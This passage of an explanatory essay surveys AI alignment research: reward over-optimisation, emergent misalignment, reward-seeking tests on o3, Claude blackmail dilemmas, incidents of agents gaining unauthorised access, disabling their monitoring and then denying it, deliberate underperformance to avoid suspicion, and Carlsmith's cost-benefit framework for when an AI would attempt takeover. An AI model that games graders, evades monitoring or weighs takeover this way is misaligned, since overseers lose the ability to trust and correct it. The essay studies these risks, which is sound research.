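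The method also becomes riskier with repeated use. An AI that takes a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster on each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Designers can instead apply the method to a whole course of action, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to do this efficiently for certain sequences of decisions. But they would then need a distribution of courses of action that they could trust.

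A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that it won't if delegating to a maximiser is highly unusual under the trusted distribution. Whether it is unusual depends on whose behaviour the distribution reflects. Programmers build optimising software every day, so a quantiliser that imitated them might well build a maximiser.

Language-model developers already use a similar method called "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so its probability of being picked is at most N times its probability of being written in a single attempt. This is the quantiliser's bound with N in place of 1/q. Another common method trains the model for a high score but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*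 (2026) proves that the result departs further from what developers intended when this penalty gets weaker or the scoring program's errors get larger. It also finds that best-of-N comes close to the best achievable compromise between a high score and a small departure.

Marklund and colleagues use a similar restraint, which keeps the AI close to the policies that look best before it has learned anything about people's values. Their result that a limited AI can improve on the status quo, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", relies on this restraint. Another reason Cross and colleagues recommend quantilisers is that they might be easier to redirect once people notice a mistake, whereas a maximiser could try to prevent the correction.

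### Penalties, revision and stopping

Designers could also penalise an AI for side effects. Holding constant every attribute its goal omits would prevent over-optimisation, but nobody can list everything an AI should leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise overall change instead, measured against the world as it would have been if the AI had never existed.

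This kind of penalty would discourage good changes as well as bad ones. If an AI saves a patient, everything the patient does afterwards is a departure from the world without the AI. A strict penalty might therefore make the AI refuse to treat anyone, or prefer cures that leave the patient bedridden, while a lenient one might permit disasters. The AI would also still be maximising its score minus the penalty, so it could exploit any flaw in how the penalty measures change.

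If people can revise the proxy as the world changes, they don't need to get everything right at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this isn't safe with every robot. In the worst case, a robot destroys a huge amount of one thing to gain a tiny amount of something in the proxy, and people do best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot never wastes resources. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, raising its value also improves the world, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started. People can update the proxy before the robot leaves that safe region, and repeat the process.

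The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to react. Suppose a proxy is reliable until conditions have changed by 10%, and a committee reviews it once a year. An AI that changes conditions by 5% a year stays within that limit between reviews, but one that changes them by 5% a week exceeds it within a month. A superintelligence could slow down to let people keep up, but its users would then give up much of the benefit of its speed.

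The least demanding method, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to switch the AI off when things start getting worse and then try a better proxy. People only need to notice the direction of change, not measure every attribute or know exactly how good the world is. In the recommendation system that trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, this would capture the early improvement and avoid the later decline.

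It works less well when the damage is delayed or hard to see. People might also blame the AI for a natural disaster, or credit it with an improvement that had another cause. Some proxies give no warning because the AI goes straight to a terrible plan instead of approaching it gradually. Stopping also requires an AI that lets people switch it off. Neth thinks building such an AI is arguably easier than finding a perfect proxy for every situation. That seems right, but a maximiser with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off.

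AIs with any of these limits would also have to compete with AIs without them. A company that picks at random from its AI's best 1% of plans may lose customers to one that always uses the top plan. A government that is confident its AI has the right goal may see the limit as a waste. Small differences add up over time. If two AIs start with equal resources, and the unlimited one's grow by 3% a year while the limited one's grow by 2%, the unlimited AI will have about 130 times as much after 500 years. Satiable AIs might fall behind in the same way, since they have less reason to keep expanding. Laws or agreements could prevent this, but they would have to bind nearly everyone who could build a powerful AI.

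### Many AIs instead of one

Carlsmith considers a version of value fragility for a future with many powerful AIs, rather than a single AI that decides everything. On this version, a future that many agents optimise intensely will be worth little to you if they all have values slightly different from yours. There are two simple arguments for it. The AIs might bargain so thoroughly that they act like a single agent with a blend of their goals. Or they might divide the universe, and each fill its share with whatever it values, such as staples or drawing pins.

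Carlsmith suspects that something is missing from this picture but doesn't find a strong argument against it. Rivals might keep each AI from getting the last few per cent of what it wants, where the worst distortions might lie, but each AI would still do the best it could with its options. Agents who must constantly deal with one another may also produce something healthier than a set of private estates, as people in a city do, but nobody has explained why the result would be good by the standards of someone whose values none of them share.

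A better reason for hope is that at least one of the AIs might have good values. Carlsmith's version assumes that none does, so this isn't strictly an objection to it, but it matters in practice. Suppose 100 AIs each control 1% of the resources, each has an independent 5% chance of having the right values, and whatever the AIs without them do is worthless. Someone with linear values should expect 5% of the possible value, the same as if a single AI with a 5% chance of having the right values controlled everything, so dividing power doesn't help them on average. For someone with the satiable values in the table, 1% of the resources is as good as all of them, so dividing power raises their chance of getting nearly everything they want from 5% to 99.4%.

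The good AI would have to keep its share, which is doubtful if the others grow faster or attack it. It could also trade for help if some of the others cared even slightly about what people value. The mixed AI in the table, for example, would give up a little of its tea for something that mattered more to the satiable part of its goal.

The assumption that the AIs' errors are independent is also doubtful. In a related result, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining several scoring programs reduces the harm from optimising a flawed score, but that the harm persists when the programs share the same errors. A hundred AIs trained on much the same text by similar methods could all make the same mistake, and the chance that any of them was good would then be close to 5% again.

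## How far the goals of today's AI systems miss their targets

Researchers can't directly measure how far a trained AI's goals are from human values, because no one has an exact account of those values. Instead, they run controlled tests in which they substitute a known standard for human values, change what a model believes about whoever judges it, or give it a fictional dilemma where one answer is obviously wrong. These measurements come from systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

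### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train chat assistants with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers as a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model for high scores from each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

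As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by KL divergence, which captures how far the model's answers had moved from its original ones. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true score from best-of-N sampling closely followed the curve d(α − βd), where α sets the initial benefit and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely, the curve was d(α − β log d), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the first curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

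Picking the best of many answers is a weak kind of search. If the true score peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that a developer would need about 50 billion before the score fell back to where it started. A superintelligence could search much more efficiently, and nobody knows whether the formula would still hold.

The proxies in this experiment were slightly distorted measures of a good answer. If their errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, as in the benign version of Goodhart's law, even large errors would have only shrunk the gains, never reversed them. But the true score fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors were distributed differently or something besides random noise contributed to the fall.

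*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only distortion.

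It is unclear whether more capable systems over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their true scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and true scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an overview of how alignment failures change with scale, cites a direct-training experiment in which a model of 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one of 1 billion. It also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, achieving higher proxy scores and lower true scores than weaker agents. These results are compatible, because a more capable model may learn a better proxy but may also be better at exploiting the proxy's remaining errors, and in direct training the same model both learns the proxy and exploits its errors.

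More human feedback helps, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the number of answers at which the true score peaked. The height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would make the peak only about 40% higher. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the peak grows very slowly under either one.

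Their theory also implies that a developer who wants to double useful optimisation must roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. It assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of the others, so a system that generalises well might need fewer comparisons. But Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to locate the peak, and a real developer doesn't have one. A developer working with human values would have to guess when to stop, or keep collecting new feedback as the model changed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can slow over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

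### When a narrow fault spreads

Some experiments start with a narrow fault in an AI's behaviour and look for changes elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this "emergent misalignment". In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which found that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks went on to misbehave more widely.

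*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat the approval of its automated grader as a separate target from doing the task properly. A partial remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so it can earn the reward without disobeying its instructions.

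These experiments are hard to place in the list of errors in an AI's goal, because one narrow bad lesson made the models worse in many situations. The damage went beyond losing secure code or honest work from an otherwise good set of values. This is a reason to doubt calculations that treat an AI's errors as independent. It also makes small errors in training more worrying than small errors in a finished goal, since a superintelligence might generalise from a bad lesson in ways its developers never tested. But a model that becomes openly malicious is easier to catch than one with a slightly distorted idea of consent.

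### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does whatever it thinks its grader will reward, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained both on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learned the reverse. Quotation marks are useful for this test because neither style is better. If both copies tended to use the style they had learned the grader prefers, the original model must have been sensitive to the grader's preferences.

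The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three aspects of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The balance between pairs of the other authorities changed comparatively little.

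A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
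|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It became honest when it learned from the documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might therefore conclude that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

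Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one style test, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The error here is that the model treats success as what the grader rewards instead of what people asked for. This does little harm when the grader judges well, but a superintelligence with this goal might deceive a grader that makes mistakes, or take control of the grading process. The experiment gives no indication of what it would do if nothing were grading it. Højmark and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. These two models could behave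 identically in training and very differently afterwards.

The study followed a single training run, used mostly short programming tasks, and tested versions of o3 that had no safety training, so its figures don't estimate how often a released product lies. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It mostly identified the right authority, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

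The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result could mean the documents didn't work properly on a new model. Still, the result is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a strong desire to please the grader.

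*Physics of RL* suggests one theoretical reason for the difference, using a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose each successful use of a strategy increases its weight by 1%. Thinking about the grader works in every kind of task, but starts out 1,000 times less common than a habit that works in only one kind. After 1,000 rounds on that kind of task alone, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 1,000 times more common. If the 1,000 rounds instead cover 100 kinds of task equally, the habit is useful in only 10 rounds, while thinking about the grader is useful in all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times more common than the habit.

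Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. It predicts that using more varied training environments, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward. This is a problem because developers need varied training to make AI broadly capable. But a real wish to help people is also useful in many kinds of task, so which general strategy training favours depends partly on how often the grader rewards something people don't want.

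### How far good training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good lessons can spread, as bad ones can, in Anthropic's Claude models. Earlier models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

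| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though they looked least like the test. In them, a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles for it, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

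Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in training. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from existing text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one experiment, training on stories about AI behaving well and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

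The blackmail itself looks more like a failure to give a moral consideration enough weight. In one example, the model recognised that its plan could count as blackmail but decided that serving its assigned goal mattered more. After training on ethical advice, the model rejected the same plan as a betrayal of basic ethical principles.

A low score on these tests isn't proof of good values. Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can hide a problem without solving it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure. Claude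 improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable.

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gives a less cheerful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are largely compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the best methods they found after many attempts, and their first attempt barely worked. Good training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on it. A superintelligence would face situations much further from its training than a fictional blackmail plot is from an advice conversation.

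### Systematic and erratic errors

The argument that a small error in an AI's goal would ruin the future assumes that the AI pursues that goal consistently. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and each is off by one unit. If every error is in the same direction, they add up to 10,000 units. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically around 100 units.

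In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, in that a single utility function fitted their choices better. Some of the models' preferences clearly gave outcomes the wrong weights. For example, they valued lives differently depending on the country, which most people would reject. However, consistent answers to questions about outcomes don't show that a model would work towards those outcomes if it had the chance.

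*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, separates models' errors into those that recur in the same direction and those that vary between attempts. It finds that failures become more erratic as models reason for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. On this evidence, a future AI that fails at a very hard task may be more likely to cause an accident than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

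Other experiments suggest that today's models don't have one fixed set of values. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on Anthropic's principles, models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, rather than as a trait a model either has or lacks.

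This is mildly reassuring about present systems, because an AI whose values change with its name is unlikely to carry out a long plan to reshape the world. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would have to manage very long tasks without losing track of its aims. So training that makes AI more capable will probably remove many erratic errors, but not necessarily consistent ones, since those are compatible with doing a task extremely well.

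### Misbehaviour outside controlled experiments

Some failures have affected real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security testing, after a mistake in the test environment gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design but took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four cases, the models were running without some of their usual safeguards. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

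By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). A few days later it described two more in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026). One of these agents then falsely denied doing so.

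Most of these failures seem to combine wrong weights with distorted concepts. An agent that breaks into a system to finish a test gives too much weight to the task and too little to other people's property. One that reads a routine instruction as permission to weaken monitoring may have a distorted idea of permission, or may have reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion. Neither agent resembles a paperclip maximiser, but the incidents show that a recognisably human goal, such as finishing an assigned job, can lead an AI to cross boundaries when it has the means.

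These cases can't reliably show how often AI systems are misaligned. Companies choose what to look for and what to publish, and a count of incidents means little without the number of tasks the agents completed safely. Formal tests may not give an accurate rate either, because models can cheat on them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, which detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious".

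Despite such behaviour, some researchers think the overall error in current models is small. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would find it a close call to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those that a typical human would reach, but would probably pick Claude's. This is one researcher's impression and not a measurement, but it puts the distance between the model's values and human ones within the range of ordinary human disagreement. Hubinger is still very worried about future systems.

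Evidence about a model's goals may get worse as AI improves. Researchers learn a lot about a model's aims from the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic and others are developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Without such tools, a more capable model with the same error in its goals could look better aligned because its written reasoning reveals less.

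## When a misaligned AI would try to take control

Misalignment does the most harm to the long-run future if the AI, rather than people, ends up steering it. While people are in charge, they can retrain an AI, restrict it or switch it off, so the harm from even a badly wrong goal is limited to what the AI does before they stop it. People would lose that ability in a takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the humans who built them.

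Many AIs would never try to take control, even if their goals were misaligned. Carlsmith lists the preconditions for an attempt in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about what happens in the world over a period long enough to seize power and then use it. For example, an AI that only wants to fetch someone a coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take longer than that.

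Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because a good personal assistant or company manager would meet them. He is less sure that the AIs will have long time horizons, since many of the tasks people want done are short. But a slight error in training could lengthen an AI's time horizon. An AI that learned to be harmless might take this to include minimising harm in the distant future, even if its developers didn't intend that.

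### Five factors in the decision

An AI that meets the preconditions still has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best alternative. Carlsmith compares its position to that of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system, with even odds of getting away with about $10 million. Five things affect the decision:

1. Satisfaction without takeover. The employee may be happy with her job and salary. For an AI, this is how good the best future without a takeover is by its own values.
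2. Ambition. The employee may want $10 million, but she would have to spend it abroad under a false name. An AI likewise has to want the world it would actually control afterwards, which a war might have ruined.
3. Inhibition. The employee may hate lying and stealing. An AI may be averse to deceiving or hurting people, even to get something it wants.
4. Chance of success. The employee's is 50%.
5. Aversion to failed attempts. The employee could go to prison. An AI could face retraining or permanent shutdown.

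Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0, leaving inhibition aside for now. An attempt with probability p of success is then worth p on average, so the AI should try only if p is greater than the value it would get under human rule.

Suppose people would let an AI have 0.1% of the resources within reach. The AI with mixed values described earlier, 99% satiable and 1% linear, would get about 0.99 of its possible value from that share, so it would risk a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99%. An AI with purely linear values would get only 0.001 of its possible value from the same share, so a chance above 0.1% would be enough.

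Inhibition and the cost of failure can change these figures a great deal. If the AI's dislike of what it would have to do lowers the value of success from 1 to 1 − i, and failure is worth −f instead of 0, it should try only if its chance of success, p, is greater than (s + f)/(1 − i + f), where s is the value it gets under human rule.

| Value under human rule (s) | Inhibition (i) | Cost of failure (f) | Success chance needed |
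|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 | never tries |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.2% |

The satisfied AI has only 0.01 to gain, so a very slight reluctance to lie or steal stops it even if success is certain. A reluctance 25 times as strong hardly affects the AI that gets 0.001. Fear of failure restrains that AI more than reluctance does, but the AI may still be hard to deter because it has almost nothing to lose.

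An AI's threshold for trying to take control also doesn't depend directly on how strange its goal is. An AI that wanted only one warehouse full of paperclips would be severely misaligned, but people could satisfy it cheaply. An AI with nearly human values could be more dangerous if it considered the human version of those values almost worthless.

### When takeover is easy

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument that a superintelligence would seize control mostly assumes that it could do so very easily and in many different ways. If so, the AI can disregard what would happen if it failed, because it almost certainly won't fail. It can also probably find a way to take control that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might mislead people using only true statements, or build a second AI without the rule. Even a small advantage from being in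 charge would then be enough reason for it to take control.

An AI that gets 0.99 of its value under human rule could therefore take over to gain the last 0.01. The same reasoning can apply to a benevolent AI. If it wanted people to be healthy and could run every health service better than they do, it would have some reason to take charge, perhaps by peaceful means. In this case, the size of the error in the AI's goals affects what it does after taking control much more than whether it takes control.

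Not every AI would try to take control. An AI might want power but reject what it would have to do to get it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if the only way to get it was to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI might also think it wrong for anyone to rule people without their consent, however well it would rule. To keep the AI from taking control, that value would have to cover every route to power, including those that nobody would recognise as a seizure.

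Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not obvious that the first superintelligence could take over alone if AI abilities increased extremely fast. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist. Some could guard the new system and look for holes in its security, and rival companies would have powerful AIs too. But people would then depend on those other AIs not to join the takeover or seize power separately. He expects that, by default, humanity will reach a point where it keeps control only if it successfully restricts its AIs' options for taking over or the AIs choose not to use those options.

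### When takeover is hard

The degree of misalignment matters a great deal if an attempt to take control could easily fail. For example, an AI that wants one paperclip and is 99.9% sure it has made it could take control and use the whole world's resources to check again. But if the attempt carried a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, it would risk much more than it could gain by removing the remaining 0.1% of doubt.

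Inhibitions also work better when there are fewer routes to power. If an AI could take over only by hacking data centres and lying to people, its developers might prevent this by training it to dislike hacking and lying, without getting its other values exactly right. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that fairly imprecise training could sometimes be enough. But the evidence from current models is mixed. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, how often o3 broke a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader would reward. An inhibition like that would be little use once the AI no longer expected to be graded.

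An AI that needs help taking control also has to share what it gains. Suppose ten AIs with different goals take over together and divide everything equally. Success is worth 0.1 instead of 1 to the linear AI, so the minimum chance of success at which it would try rises from 0.1% to 1%. For the mixed AI, that minimum rises from 99% to about 99.9%, because a tenth of everything is barely better for it than what it already has.

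A commenter on Carlsmith's framework argues that even a powerful AI would usually gain more from trade than from war. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them, whereas a war would use up a lot of resources and turn both people and other AIs against it. The wealth it could get lawfully might also grow along with its chance of winning. This argument is persuasive for an AI with rivals of similar strength, but much less so for one that could quickly defeat everyone else, because it would lose little in a war and could take by force whatever it might otherwise trade for.

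### Why the AI might dislike a human future

Whether value is fragile also affects an AI's decision to take over, because the AI judges a human-run future by its own values. Suppose it has a slightly distorted idea of friendship and wants as much of that kind of friendship as possible. If people stay in control, they may eventually fill the galaxies with human friendship. If value isn't fragile, that future might be worth 95% as much to the AI as its ideal one, and it would need a 95% chance of success to attempt a takeover. If value is fragile, the human future might be worth only 0.1% as much, and the AI would have the same low threshold as a paperclip maximiser, even though its values are only slightly off.

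Fragility would therefore harm people by making the AI's future worth less to them and by making the AI more eager to bring that future about. Both people and the AI would see nearly everything they cared about at stake.

There are several ways to avoid this conflict. People might never strongly optimise the future for a single set of values, and a varied world would be more likely to contain something the AI liked. An AI that cared mostly about doing its present work well might not mind what happened in a million years. People could also agree to leave it some resources, as they do with one another. Another commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubts that much of this would help, because he expects almost no overlap between the AI's values and human ones. There would be that little overlap if training went badly wrong, but this assumes much more than a small error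 in training.

### Whether misalignment leads to power-seeking

In June 2026 Thorstad objected to the inference that misaligned AIs will disempower humanity. He pointed out that even a fondness for green tea counts as misalignment, which undermines the informal version of the argument. He also examined a mathematical version, based on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they proved that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping more outcomes within reach.

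In a simple model, an AI can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that it will prefer to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the AI can never leave once it enters, such as counting various numbers of sheep. If Dreamland has 990 states, the same reasoning implies that 99% of AIs will go there and stay. So either the danger is easy to remove, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do. He also points out that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering everyone. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce the AI's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents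 to interact with.

Thorstad's last objection is that goals aren't chosen at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her would make most of the options crimes, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to want to commit one. Carlsmith mentions a similar remark by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that cars work even though most arrangements of their parts wouldn't.

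These objections refute the claim that misalignment alone, or the large number of possible bad goals, makes takeover likely, but there are other arguments for worrying about it. If takeover is very easy, as Carlsmith argues, an AI needs only a slight preference for being in charge to attempt it. Thorstad can answer that an AI with a decent grasp of morality would give human disempowerment enough weight to rule it out. But the AI would have to recognise disempowerment in unfamiliar forms and care about avoiding it.

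Some conflict could also arise even if an AI's goals aren't bizarre. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect powerful AIs' goals to conflict with human ones because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI.

Finally, there could be danger even if few AIs sought power. If 50 different systems each had an independent 1% chance of having goals that led it to try to take control, the chance that at least one would try is about 40%. That would be serious if one system were enough to succeed, but much less so if the others could stop it. The overall probability depends on how developers train these systems and how much power they give them.

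### Paying AIs not to rebel

People could also make takeover less attractive by giving AIs something to lose. Forethought considers an AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, and has a 50% chance of successful takeover. To deter it, people would have to offer it more than half the universe's resources. Giving up that much would be ruinous, the AI would find the offer hard to believe, and the resources might help it seize the rest.

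If developers had trained the AI to be cautious about resources, the price could be tiny. Suppose it has the utility function that Forethought recommends, with the caution level α at 0.01 per dollar, and assigns a 51% chance to people keeping their promise to pay. The promised sum x must satisfy 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, so x must be at least about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less cautious would need about $1,000 a day, which is still far less than a superintelligence's work would be worth.

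The difference also applies to smaller favours. If helping with safety research would lower an AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%, Forethought calculates that people would have to offer the linear AI almost 2% of the universe for that help, and the cautious one $1.99.

But no sum is enough if the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in a takeover than to receive the payment. In this example, no offer would be enough if the AI had a 52% chance of success, because the promise can never be worth more than 0.51 to it. The method can't restrain an AI that is sure of winning, and it might only persuade a weaker one to wait until its chances improve. It also depends on the AI staying cautious when the stakes become astronomical, which is uncertain. Other people or AIs could try to buy the AI's services too, though Forethought thinks a cautious AI would probably trust its developer's payments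 more than an outsider's.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on schemers (AIs that secretly work against their developers for their own ends) that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI faces replacement by a stronger model that may not share its goals, so even one with linear values, to which each extra unit of resources matters equally, might accept a deal. Suppose it had a 0.5% chance of controlling the future and was 60% confident that people would honor an offer of 1% of the future's resources. The offer would be worth 0.6% of those resources in expectation, slightly more than the 0.5% it could expect from rebelling. In return, it could reveal its misalignment, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research, which could help people prevent a takeover by its successor.

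Trust is a large obstacle. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable when judging what is true, because humans have so much control over them. Researchers already train models on invented documents, as in the experiments on o3, so a model has good reason to wonder whether an offer is another test. An AI that admits it is misaligned also gives away its most valuable secret before it gets anything in return, and it may not remember the conversation afterwards.

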